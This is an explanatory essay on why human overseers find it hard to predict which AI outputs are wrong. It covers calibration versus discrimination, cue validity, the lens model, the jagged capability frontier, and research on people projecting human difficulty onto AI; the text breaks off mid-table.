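# Why human overseers struggle to forecast where AI systems will fail

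## What does it mean to forecast where an AI system will fail?

Forecasting where an AI system will fail means judging, before checking, which of its outputs or tasks are likely to go wrong. The people who most need these forecasts are overseers, meaning anyone responsible for checking an AI system's output or for deciding where others may use it. A programmer who approves code that a language model wrote is an overseer, and so is a hospital manager who decides which patient letters a model may draft. The system usually produces more than they can check, so they check only part of it, which they choose by guessing where the errors are. This choice of which outputs or tasks get a limited amount of human checking is called scrutiny allocation.

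Software companies keep unusually good records of human review falling behind AI output. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI. Developers there submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before the change goes in. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which could mean that the missing reviews would have found little. But He and colleagues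 point out that counts of undone changes miss many defects, and they leave open how to allocate scarce human attention.

That firm is one case, and a favourable one, with no cap on its AI budget. Public code shows some of the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the median amount of code submitted by regular contributors to open-source AI research projects rose 183% between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Pull requests with traces of AI use got human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, though the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. Using AI to review the code as well does not seem to solve the problem. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that developers who review with AI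 have less difficulty with volume, although heavy volume may be what leads them to use the tools.

A more extreme case occurred in mathematics in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of errors. A mathematician with a free week can closely read only a handful of the other 719, so they have to choose which ones to read.

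*Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of this kind of work, treats the choice as a rule in which the reviewer combines the available clues into a signal of risk and checks the outputs for which that signal is high enough. Every minute of checking delays the waiting tasks, so reviewers become more selective as attention gets scarcer. They become less selective when errors do more harm. The rule can work only as well as the signal predicts actual errors.

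### Three judgments that people run together

Someone who asks how far to trust an AI system may want to know any of three things. The first is its overall error rate, such as how many of 1,000 outputs will be wrong. The second is which tasks the system will get wrong, forecast before it produces any output. The third is whether a specific output they already have is wrong.

These judgments rest on different evidence and serve different decisions. Testing the system on a sample of past tasks gives the error rate, which may be all that a buyer needs, but it doesn't show where the errors are likely to be. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and for that a manager needs a forecast for each item, or at least for each kind of item. A reviewer giving a verdict has far more evidence, because they can read the answer itself. But there is too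 little time to read every answer, so someone still has to decide which ones to review.

A forecaster can be good at one of these judgments and bad at another. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) shows this in language models rather than people. Each model estimated the probability that it would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately attempted them. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the tasks they could not.

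### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate abilities. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a person who reports 75% confidence over many trials and is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are right. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher error probabilities to wrong outputs than to right ones.

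A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For an overseer, it is the probability that they gave a randomly chosen wrong output a higher chance of error than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

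Suppose 50 outputs in a batch of 1,000 are wrong. One overseer, who knows the system's record, gives every output a 5% chance of being wrong. This overseer is perfectly calibrated, since 5% of the outputs are wrong, but the forecasts have an AUC of 0.5 and the overseer can't tell a manager which outputs to check. A colleague gives each of the 50 wrong outputs a 40% chance of being wrong and each of the 950 right ones a 20% chance. The colleague's forecasts are badly calibrated, averaging 21%, about four times the true rate. But they separate wrong outputs from right ones perfectly, so checking the 50 outputs with the highest forecasts would find every error.

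*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) draws the same contrast between two imaginary AI systems. Model A reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and is right 80% of the time, so its average confidence is eight points too high. Model A does better on a standard calibration score, but only Model B's confidence helps a user see which answers to doubt. Real confidence signals fall between these two cases. Cacioli measured confidence as the probability each model assigned to the words of its own answer, and found AUCs of 0.76 to 0.85 for four small open models on one set of trivia questions.

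An overseer deciding what to check first needs forecasts with good discrimination. Adding ten points to every forecast changes their calibration but not the order of the queue. Calibration also matters when deciding how much to check, or whether to use the system at all. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that bad calibration leads people to misread a confidence score, whereas a score with zero discrimination contains no information.

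### What a cue is worth

Overseers cannot see errors they have not checked for, so they rely on cues. A cue is an observable feature that a person uses to infer something they cannot observe directly, such as the chance of an error. Possible cues include an answer's length, its topic, and how hard the question looks. Cue validity is a term from psychology for how strongly a cue is actually related to the outcome.

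Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that an overseer has time to check 200. An overseer who picks the 200 at random will find 10 errors on average, because 5% of the outputs are wrong. Picking them by a cue unrelated to error gives the same average, however sensible the cue seems. If the cue is valid and 10% of the outputs it flags are wrong, the overseer will find 20 errors. If the cue is misleading and only 2% of the flagged outputs are wrong, the overseer will find 4, fewer than random checking would find on average.

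| How the overseer picks 200 outputs | Share of checked outputs that are wrong | Errors found | Errors missed | Share of all errors missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, or by an unrelated cue | 5% | 10 | 40 | 80% | 0.50 |
| By a valid cue | 10% | 20 | 30 | 60% | 0.61 |
| By a misleading cue | 2% | 4 | 46 | 92% | 0.44 |

(The AUC here treats the cue as a forecast with two levels, flagged and unflagged, and counts a tie as half.)

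Even the valid cue is not very good, since it misses 30 of the 50 errors and nine in ten checks go to outputs that were fine. The misleading cue does harm mainly when the overseer doesn't know it misleads, because it draws attention away from the 800 unflagged outputs, which contain 46 of the errors. An overseer who knew this could check 200 of the unflagged outputs instead and expect to catch 11.5 errors.

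An overseer also catches fewer errors as systems improve. If only 5 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, and the valid cue still flags two-fifths of them, 200 checks will find 2 errors. All of these figures are generous because they depend on the overseer recognising every wrong output they check.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, define the wrong-answer exposure ratio as the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. They built a test set of 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews, or 20%. Random review left 80% of the wrong answers exposed, as in the table. Ranking the answers by estimated risk reduced that to 60.5%, close to the minimum of 60% possible with 144 reviews and 360 errors. But the ratio does not measure how many of the errors caught can be corrected. A second ranking, which took into account how severe and how fixable each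 error was likely to be, caught nearly the same number of wrong answers. A reviewer could correct about 102 of these from the evidence supplied, compared with about 43 for the ranking by risk alone.

### Difficulty, and the jagged frontier

Difficulty is one of the first cues that come to mind for predicting where mistakes will occur. A senior engineer reviewing a junior's work will probably start with the hard parts, because people are most likely to make mistakes there. It would be natural to review an AI system's work the same way.

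"Hard" can mean two things here. Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, measured by the share who fail it or the time they need. These two measures can disagree. Most adults can add up forty numbers, though it takes them minutes, while a question about an obscure capital city takes seconds and most get it wrong. Perceived difficulty is how hard a task seems to the person judging it, which may differ from human difficulty. For example, a trick question that catches nearly everyone can look trivial. Overseers rarely know how many people would fail a given task, so in practice they have to rely on perceived difficulty. If they infer that the machine probably got a task wrong because it looks hard, they can therefore be mistaken for two reasons. The task may not be hard for people, or it may be hard for people but easy for the machine.

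The second kind of break is why people call the uneven boundary of AI capability a "jagged frontier", since a system may do hard tasks and fail easy ones. The phrase comes from a 2023 study of highly skilled workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, generative AI in that study improved workers' performance by as much as 40% on tasks inside the boundary and lowered it by an average of 19 percentage points on tasks outside it. The boundary has moved a long way since then but is still jagged. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, tested models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to get all four versions of a task right on every repeat,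 the average for those five fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The test was built only from starting prompts that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail on easy tasks in general. Even so, few people would think to check for these failures in models of a generation that also does research mathematics.

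An AI system is jagged only in comparison with people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index that reflects this. For each task, the index takes the difference between the model's score and the human average, measured in units of the spread among humans. The index is the standard deviation of those differences across tasks. A system that beats people by the same margin on every task scores zero, as does one that trails them by the same margin on every task. An overseer's sense of what is hard would carry over fairly well to such a system, but it may not carry over to a jagged one, whatever causes the unevenness. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a person who is good at one thing is often good at similar things, but that inference fails for current AI.

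How much this matters for oversight depends on whether overseers use human difficulty as a cue when they forecast a machine's errors, and whether that cue is valid for machines. The first is a question of cue utilisation, which is how strongly a person's judgment depends on a cue, whether or not the cue is valid. If machines fail where people fail, overseers who rely on difficulty are in the position of the overseer who finds 20 errors. If machine errors are unrelated to human difficulty, these overseers find 10 and probably believe they are doing better. If the errors cluster on tasks that look easy, they find 4.

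Early evidence is mixed on whether human judgments of difficulty predict where AI will fail. Morris and colleagues cite the 2023 worker study as finding no correlation between how hard people think a task is and whether AI can do it. In *SciPredict* (2026), models and human experts predicted the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions the experts had rated as easier, and the experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

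## How do people judge what will be hard for someone else?

Psychologists studied how people forecast one another's mistakes long before there were AI systems to oversee. A teacher has to guess which parts of a lesson the class won't follow, and a doctor has to guess which instructions a patient will misunderstand. Most of the experiments use simpler material, such as word lists and trivia questions. They suggest that people judge what others will find hard much as they judge what they will find hard themselves. The theory behind this work comes from research on how people judge their own memory.

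### How people judge their own knowledge

In a typical experiment, a participant studies pairs of words such as "flu" and "sick". After each pair, they estimate how likely they are to recall the second word when they later see the first. Psychologists call this estimate a judgment of learning. The researchers then test the participant's recall and compare the results with the estimates.

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued that people infer how well they will remember something from whatever cues they have, usually without noticing that they are doing so. On this "cue-utilisation" account, the accuracy of the judgments depends on whether those cues also predict the test result. Koriat rejected the simplest explanation, which is that people can sense how strong a memory is and report it. That explanation would account for why the judgments are usually moderately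 accurate, since the strength of the memory would drive both the judgment and the recall.

Koriat sorted the cues into three groups:

- Intrinsic cues are features of the material that make it seem easy or hard, such as how closely two words are related.
- Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of learning, such as how often or how long the person studied the item, and what technique they used.
- Mnemonic cues are signals from the person's own thinking, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind or how familiar a question feels.

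Intrinsic and extrinsic cues can affect a judgment directly, when someone applies a theory such as "I have seen this pair twice, so I should remember it", or indirectly, by changing how easy the item feels. People use mnemonic cues without applying a theory, by taking the feeling of ease as a sign that they know something.

People don't give these cues the right weights. In Koriat's four experiments, item difficulty affected judgments about as much as it affected recall, but repetition and study time affected judgments much less than recall. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* (Wei, Soderstrom and Meade, 2025), a review of this research, reports that repeated practice raised recall from 55% to 85%, while participants' predictions rose only from 50% to 65%. Practice therefore made their calibration worse, but it improved their discrimination, meaning their ability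 to tell which pairs they would recall. Koriat's explanation is that they came to rely less on how hard a pair looked and more on mnemonic cues, such as whether they had recalled it last time.

When people make the judgment matters for a similar reason. In an experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, judgments made immediately after study correlated 0.38 with later recall, while those made after a short delay correlated 0.90. The usual explanation is that after a delay people try to recall the word before they judge, and whether they succeed predicts later recall far better than how the pair looked on the screen. Some brain-imaging results fit the fuel-gauge view, but Wei and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence supports inference.

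### A valid cue and a misleading one

Relatedness is one valid cue. People expect to recall related pairs better than unrelated ones, and they do. Koriat (2008) found that people also remember items better when they learned them easily, so someone who uses ease of learning to predict what they will remember will usually be right.

Even a valid cue can mislead someone who gives it too much weight. Koriat describes an experiment in which participants studied related pairs until they had recalled them twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. Participants predicted that they would recall the related pairs better, but they later recalled the unrelated pairs better because the extra practice more than made up for the lack of a connection.

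Font size is the standard example of a misleading cue. Rhodes and Castel (2008), in *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, showed participants words in either 18-point or 48-point type. Participants expected to remember the large words better, but size had little effect on recall. According to Ball et al. (2014), the illusion persisted after repeated rounds of study and testing, and even when the experimenters told participants that font size did not affect memory.

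The illusion doesn't appear in every setting. *Do Judgments of Learning Impair Recall When Uninformative Cues Are Salient?* (Double, 2023) varied the font size of word pairs and found almost no effect on judgments in two experiments. In one, the average prediction was 64.0% for regular type and 63.7% for large type. Double also notes that some studies have found a small real effect of font size on recall, so the cue may be slightly informative.

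### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. A judge cannot see the outcome itself, only a set of cues that lie between the judge and the outcome. Cue validity describes the side of the lens that faces the outcome, and cue utilisation the side that faces the judge. In the 1960s, psychologists who followed Brunswik expressed the accuracy of a judge as an equation:

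r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- R_e is how well the cues predict the outcome when a statistician gives each of them the best possible weight.
- R_s is how well a weighted sum of the same cues reproduces the judgments. It is low if the judge is erratic or relies on something else.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the right proportions.
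- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained in the outcomes and in the judgments. It is above zero if the judge has picked up something useful that is not on the list of cues, or combines the cues in some useful way that a weighted sum misses.

The two square roots measure how much the weighted sums leave unexplained.

The equation is simple with a single cue. Suppose the cue is how hard a question looks, and that it correlates at 0.6 with how many people get the question wrong (its validity) and at 0.7 with a judge's forecasts (its utilisation). G is 1 because there is only one weight, so the judge cannot get the proportions wrong. If the unexplained parts are unrelated, C is 0 and so is the second half of the equation. The judge's accuracy is then validity times utilisation, or 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

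If the judge followed the cue perfectly, accuracy would rise only to 0.6. If the cue had a validity of 0, accuracy would be 0 however consistently the judge used it. If the cue pointed slightly the wrong way, with a validity of −0.3, accuracy would be −0.21, and a more consistent judge would do worse. Judges can't work out a cue's validity from how consistently they apply it.

The second half of the equation accounts for what a judge knows beyond the cue. If C were 0.3 in the first example, this half would add 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.17, and accuracy would rise from 0.42 to 0.59. Likewise, an overseer who forecasts errors mainly from difficulty could do better than difficulty alone allows if they have other valid knowledge of the system.

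When there are several cues, the judge also has to weight them properly. Suppose relatedness has a validity of 0.6, font size has a validity of 0, and the two are uncorrelated. A judge whose predictions correlate 0.3 with relatedness and 0.6 with font size follows the cues fairly closely but relies mostly on the invalid one. G is only about 0.45, and accuracy (with C at 0) is 0.18. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* describes how accuracy suffers both when people rely on invalid cues and when they fail to rely on valid ones.

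People can give weight to the wrong features when they judge what others will remember. *Metamemory for pictures of naturalistic scenes* (Undorf and Bröder, 2021) describes earlier research in which people judged which photographs of scenes were memorable. Their judgments did not correlate with which scenes other people remembered. They thought beautiful and interesting scenes were easier to remember, but if anything these scenes were harder to remember. Experts on human and computer vision had similar misconceptions.

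Undorf and Bröder's own participants did better. In the first experiment, 56 students each looked at 96 scenes and estimated, immediately after each one, how likely they were to recognise it later. They correctly expected to do better with colour pictures and with scenes of a kind that was rare in the set, and the average G was 0.40. Across three experiments, people combined several cues, most of which were valid. Undorf and Bröder point out that the earlier research asked for a yes or no about memorability, while theirs asked for a graded estimate straight after study, which may partly explain the difference.

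### From judging oneself to judging others

People judging what someone else knows lack the best cues, because they can't feel how quickly an answer comes to another person's mind. They can still use the material itself and their own experience of it, which help somewhat. Koriat notes that one person's judgments of learning moderately predict what another person will remember, possibly because both find the same items hard.

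There are two main accounts of how people use their own experience to judge what others will find hard. In the better-known one, set out by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson in 1999, people anchor and adjust. If you ask someone how many of their classmates know the capital of Australia, they start from whether they know it themselves, then correct for how their classmates differ from them. People tend to correct too little because correcting takes effort, while starting from their own knowledge is automatic. This would explain the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know an answer to overestimate how many others know it.

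The alternative to anchoring extends Koriat's cue account to judgments about other people. On this view, a judge's own knowledge is one cue among others, which they use if it is available and they think it relevant. If a judge has no particular reason to answer the question first, anchoring implies that they will still consult their own knowledge, while the cue account implies that they may not.

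*The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) built on three earlier experiments that used trivia questions to test how well people predict what others know. In the first, 128 people recruited online estimated what percentage of the other participants would know the answer to each of 40 questions. Half answered each question before estimating, while the other half made all their estimates before answering any questions. Estimates from those who answered first had an average correlation of 0.65 with how many participants actually knew each answer, compared with 0.57 for the others.

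Those who answered first also relied more on their own experience. They gave lower estimates for questions that had taken them longer and higher ones for questions they had got right, and both tendencies were weaker in the other group. People needed about 12 seconds to answer a question, but those who only had to estimate took about 6 seconds in all, which suggests that many of them never found out whether they knew the answer. This may explain why they relied less on their own experience. It is also some evidence against the idea that everyone starts from their own knowledge, although a quick feeling of familiarity could be enough of a starting point.

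The second experiment added feedback. Another 128 students judged the difficulty of 80 questions, with or without answering them first, and with or without seeing the correct answer. Answering first and seeing the correct answer each independently improved their ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, but seeing the answer helped more. The answer to a trivia question is a clue to its difficulty, because a judge can see whether the answer is well known or obscure.

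Solutions don't always help people judge difficulty. In 1996, Kelley and Jacoby found that people who saw an anagram together with its solution got worse at estimating how hard it was for others. They lost the chance to struggle with the anagram themselves, and the solution gave them little information about its difficulty.

The third experiment was designed to find cases in which judges' own experience would mislead them. It included questions that most people get wrong in the same way, such as which restaurant chain has the most branches. (The answer was then Subway, but many people say McDonald's.) Seventeen questions qualified because fewer than a quarter of participants gave the right answer and more than a quarter gave the same wrong one.

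Judges who answered these questions and got no feedback did no better than chance at ranking them by difficulty. A wrong answer that comes to mind quickly feels just like knowledge, and these judges expected more people to know the answers to the questions they themselves had got wrong than to those they had got right. Once judges saw the correct answers, they stopped using their own speed to judge difficulty. The most accurate judges answered first and then learned whether they were right.

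### When knowing the answer makes judgment worse

Tullis and Feder then tested how people's judgments change as they become experts. In their first experiment, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered a question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of people would know it without having studied it. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the same questions, which gave the actual percentages.

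By the third round, the students overestimated other people's knowledge more than they had in the first, and they were also worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. Both changes were fairly small but clear. The second is the bigger problem for anyone deciding where to direct help or checking.

The lens model helps to explain the decline. In the first round, whether a student knew an answer, and how long it took them, helped predict how many others would know it. By the third round the students knew nearly all the answers and could give them quickly, so these cues hardly varied between questions and had become less valid. The students noticed this to some extent and relied less and less on their own experience. Their utilisation of these cues was too high in the first round and then fell faster than the cues' validity did. G also fell, which Tullis and Feder interpret as more noise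 in the estimates.

This doesn't fit the usual explanation of the curse of knowledge, that experts can't suppress what they know. If that were the problem, experts would rely on their own experience more than its validity justified, and the gap would widen as they learned, but it narrowed. In a later experiment, Tullis and Feder got participants to rely less on their own knowledge, and their estimates didn't improve. They conclude that experts struggle mainly because they lack good cues about novices to replace their own lost experience.

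Their explanation may also explain why the curse of knowledge is so hard to reduce. Tullis and Feder cite studies in which warnings, instructions to take the other person's perspective, and financial incentives all failed to reduce it. People cannot supply information they don't have, however hard they try. Some evidence still supports anchoring, since Epley and colleagues found that people correct less for differences in perspective when they are short of time or have little incentive to be accurate. Anchoring may describe what people do when they have already answered the question, but it doesn't seem to be a necessary first step.

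### What judges learn about a particular person

Judges predict another person's performance better when they have cues about that person. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues review, Learners studied sentences over several rounds and predicted which ones they would recall. Two other groups read the same sentences and predicted the Learners' recall. Listeners heard each Learner's answers during the test, while Observers heard only noise. All three groups were about equally accurate in the first round. After that, the Listeners predicted as well as the Learners, and both did better than the Observers.

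People with too few cues can do no better than chance, as happened when they tried to predict which photographs of faces another person would recognise. Teachers are in a better position. They use about six cues on average when they judge a student, and the most informative is the student's past performance.

Wei and colleagues adapt Koriat's account to cover these findings. Their model separates the judge's mnemonic cues from the learner's and adds social cues, such as how likeable the learner is or whether they have a part-time job. Judges who are shown the learner's past scores and response times can use them, but only by relying on a theory of what they mean, which can be wrong. For example, people who spend a long time on an item usually conclude that it is hard and expect to forget it, but when they watch someone else spend a long time on an item, they tend to expect that person to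 remember it better. If they have studied the items themselves first, they interpret the other person's study time as they would their own.

Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Differentiating Mental Models of Self and Others* (2023), turned this kind of learning into a mathematical model. It borrows from the theory of exam design the idea that success depends on the gap between a person's ability, a, and the difficulty of the problem, d:

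p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Here p is roughly the share of items that the person gets right. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises towards 100% as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty. The same formula describes how a judge predicts another person's score, using the judge's own estimates of a and d. According to Kumar and colleagues, judges estimate the other person's ability as their own plus some difference δ, which starts near zero and changes as they see the other person's results. For difficulty, they reuse their own impression of how hard the problem is.

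For example, suppose a judge with an ability of 0.5 faces two sets of 12 problems. The first set feels moderately hard to them (d = 0.5) and the second harder (d = 1.5). Leaving out the random noise in the full model, they expect to get about 6 right in the first set and 3 in the second. If they then learn from earlier results that a colleague is better (δ = 1), they will predict about 9 for the colleague in the first set and 6 in the second. The judge expects the colleague to do better on both sets but still to struggle more with the second, as the judge did.

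Kumar and colleagues compared this model with two rivals. In the first, judges learn about the other person only from that person's scores, not from their own experience. In the second, judges always assume that the other person is exactly like them. To test all three models, the researchers had 128 people classify animal pictures in 16 sets of 12. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another person, who was one of the 16 best or 16 worst performers in an earlier group. Half of the participants then saw both real scores, while the rest saw neither.

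Participants who saw the scores could tell within a few sets whether the performer was strong or weak, but they kept predicting lower scores on the sets they had found hard themselves. Participants who saw no scores did the same, and their predictions were still better than chance. Only the model in which judges learn the other person's ability but keep their own sense of difficulty predicts both patterns.

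Seeing the other person's scores almost eliminated participants' average error, which shrank from 0.60 of an item to 0.08. But it didn't help them tell which sets that person would do badly on, which is what someone deciding where to look for errors needs to know. The correlation between each participant's predictions and the other person's real scores averaged 0.41 without feedback and only 0.28 with it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that one person's scores cover too narrow a range to show good discrimination. This doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the experiment paired both groups of participants with the same 32 people. Participants who saw the scores may instead have reacted too much to the most recent one.

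### Why this works among humans, and what it would take elsewhere

Reusing one's own sense of difficulty works because people mostly find the same things hard. Tullis and Feder compared how hard their trivia questions were for their own students with how hard the same questions were for two earlier samples, published in 1980 and 2013. The correlations were 0.87 and 0.89. Overall knowledge differed more. The students got 44% of the questions right, compared with 35% in the 2013 sample. Someone who knew which questions the 2013 group found hard could have forecast the students' results very well after adjusting for the students' greater knowledge, as δ does.

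Kumar and colleagues say their model could easily be extended to other populations, or even to artificial agents, by treating both populations as samples from a larger one. This is mathematically true, but δ raises or lowers all the predictions together and can't change the order of the tasks, so the extension would fail for a jagged system.

A judge may find it easy to count the steaming mugs in a photograph and very hard to prove a theorem. If they learn only a single δ, they will always give an AI system a better chance with the mugs than with the theorem. If the system is in fact more reliable at theorems, seeing more of its overall scores will only improve the judge's estimate of its average performance. In the lens model's terms, the judge would rely on the cue as much as before, although it was no longer valid. To correct the error, they would have to learn a separate δ for each kind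 of task or stop relying on their own sense of difficulty. Experiments on people's expectations of AI are needed to show whether they do carry their sense of difficulty over to it.

### From judging to choosing

Overseers also have to use their judgments of difficulty to choose what to check, and people who judge difficulty well don't necessarily choose well. Schulz, Bröder and colleagues (2026), in *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions*, gave 112 people a list of 60 German nouns to learn. Half the nouns were common and half rare, and half appeared in normal type and half in aLtErNaTiNg capitals. One group estimated how likely they were to recall each word, and the other chose about 30 words to study again.

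The first group's judgments followed word frequency closely. On average, they gave common words a 50% chance of recall and rare words a 27% chance, and they actually recalled 40% and 21%. The second group only slightly preferred to study rare words, choosing 56% of them and 44% of the common ones. If they had chosen on the same basis as the first group's judgments, they would have picked mostly rare words. On a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, word frequency had an effect of 0.71 on judgments and 0.07 on choices.

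This is partly because people used the same cue in opposite directions. Among those whose choices depended noticeably on word frequency, 36 preferred rare words and 19 preferred common ones. Some participants sought out the words in alternating capitals, while others avoided them. Schulz and colleagues suggest that some people may not have wanted to spend more time on words that were unpleasant to read, or may have underestimated how much another look would help. The comparison is imperfect because one group used a scale from 0 to 100, while the other answered yes or no and had to keep to a quota. The participants were also managing their own learning rather than checking someone else's work. But overseers have quotas too, and some outputs are more tedious to check than others, so an overseer might know where the errors probably are and still spend the time elsewhere.

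## Do people assume that AI finds hard what humans find hard?

Until recently, there was little direct evidence on whether people expect AI to struggle with the tasks they find hard themselves. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers had estimated task difficulty for humans and for AI separately, without properly comparing the two. In the most direct test so far, *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) found that people expect AI to do worse on tasks that humans find hard, but the drop they expect is only about half as steep as it is for other people.

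### The human projection hypothesis

Dreyfuss and Raux call this tendency human projection, which is the assumption that task features which predict human performance also predict AI performance. Their theory has two parts. The first is a mental model, meaning a person's internal picture of what an agent can do and where it errs. In this model, every agent has a single level of ability, θ, and every task has a single level of difficulty, δ. Together these determine the agent's chance of success, p(θ, δ), which meets three conditions:

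- It never falls as ability rises.
- It never rises as difficulty rises.
- A success is stronger evidence of high ability if the task was hard, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability if the task was easy.

The logistic formula that Kumar and colleagues used meets all three conditions. The model ranks all agents in a single order, so it cannot represent an agent that is better than another at one kind of task but worse at a second.

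The second part is the projection itself. The observer knows how hard a task is for people, δ_H, but not how hard it is for the AI, δ_A. Their impression of the AI's difficulty is a weighted average of the two:

perceived AI difficulty = λ·δ_H + (1 − λ)·δ_A

The weight λ is the degree of projection and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 10 for people and 50 for the AI, on a scale from 0 to 100. An observer who projects fully (λ = 1) will estimate its difficulty for the AI as 10, and one who projects halfway (λ = 0.5) will estimate it as 30.

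Dreyfuss and Raux show how a sensible person could end up with such an average. The observer starts from the guess that the task is as hard for the AI as it is for people, then receives a noisy hint about how hard it really is for the AI. The best way to combine the two gives

λ = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_H²)

where σ_s is the amount of noise in the hint and σ_H is how unsure the observer was of the starting guess. If the noise is twice as large as that uncertainty, λ is 0.8. Someone who knows almost nothing about a system will therefore project almost fully, and for this reason Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. It may be the best guess available to a new user, even when it turns out to be a bad one.

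### What a single success or failure reveals

The third condition matters most for how people react to errors. To see why, suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be a high type or a low type. The high type succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. The low type succeeds on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones.

If the agent fails an easy task, the observer compares how often each type fails easy tasks. The high type fails 5% of them and the low type 40%, so the probability that this is the high type falls from 0.50 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 0.11. The other three cases work the same way.

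| What the observer sees | Chance of this for the high type | Chance of this for the low type | New belief that the agent is the high type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Failure on a hard task | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Success on an easy task | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Success on a hard task | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

Failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones change the observer's view of the agent most. They also change forecasts for tasks the observer hasn't seen yet. The observer initially gives the agent a 40% chance of succeeding at a hard task. This falls to 25% if the agent fails a different hard task, and to 17% if it fails an easy one. That is reasonable if the agent is a person, since someone who can't add two fractions probably can't solve an equation full of them.

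The inference does not hold if the agent's errors are unrelated to human difficulty. Suppose the observer is deciding whether a system gets 90% or 60% of tasks right, whatever their difficulty. Any failure should lower the probability they give to 90% from 0.50 to 0.20. An observer who used the table instead would overreact to a failure on an easy task and underreact to a failure on a hard one.

Seeing more results doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a system gets 82% of tasks right, whether they are easy or hard. Neither type in the table fits it, but an observer who watches it do many tasks of both kinds will become almost certain that it is the high type, because the low type would almost never succeed on hard tasks. The observer will then expect it to fail 5% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, when it fails 18% of each. An observer deciding what to check will concentrate on the hard tasks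 and neglect the easy ones, where the system fails more than three times as often as they expect.

### Forecasts about ChatGPT and school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and had adults solve them online to measure what percentage of people failed each one. In August 2023, they gave each problem once to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but its success was uncorrelated with how hard people found the problems. It failed around a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including ones that almost everyone could solve.

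The researchers then asked other people to forecast these results. Each participant solved ten problems. For each problem, 222 participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had answered correctly, and the other 911 estimated the chance that ChatGPT had. The researchers never mentioned difficulty. More accurate forecasts gave participants a better chance of a small bonus.

| | Forecasts about a person | Forecasts about ChatGPT |
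|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of success | 64% | 80% |
| Forecast for the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Forecast for the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Slope on human difficulty | −0.65 | −0.32 |
| Variation in forecasts explained by difficulty | 39% | 12% |

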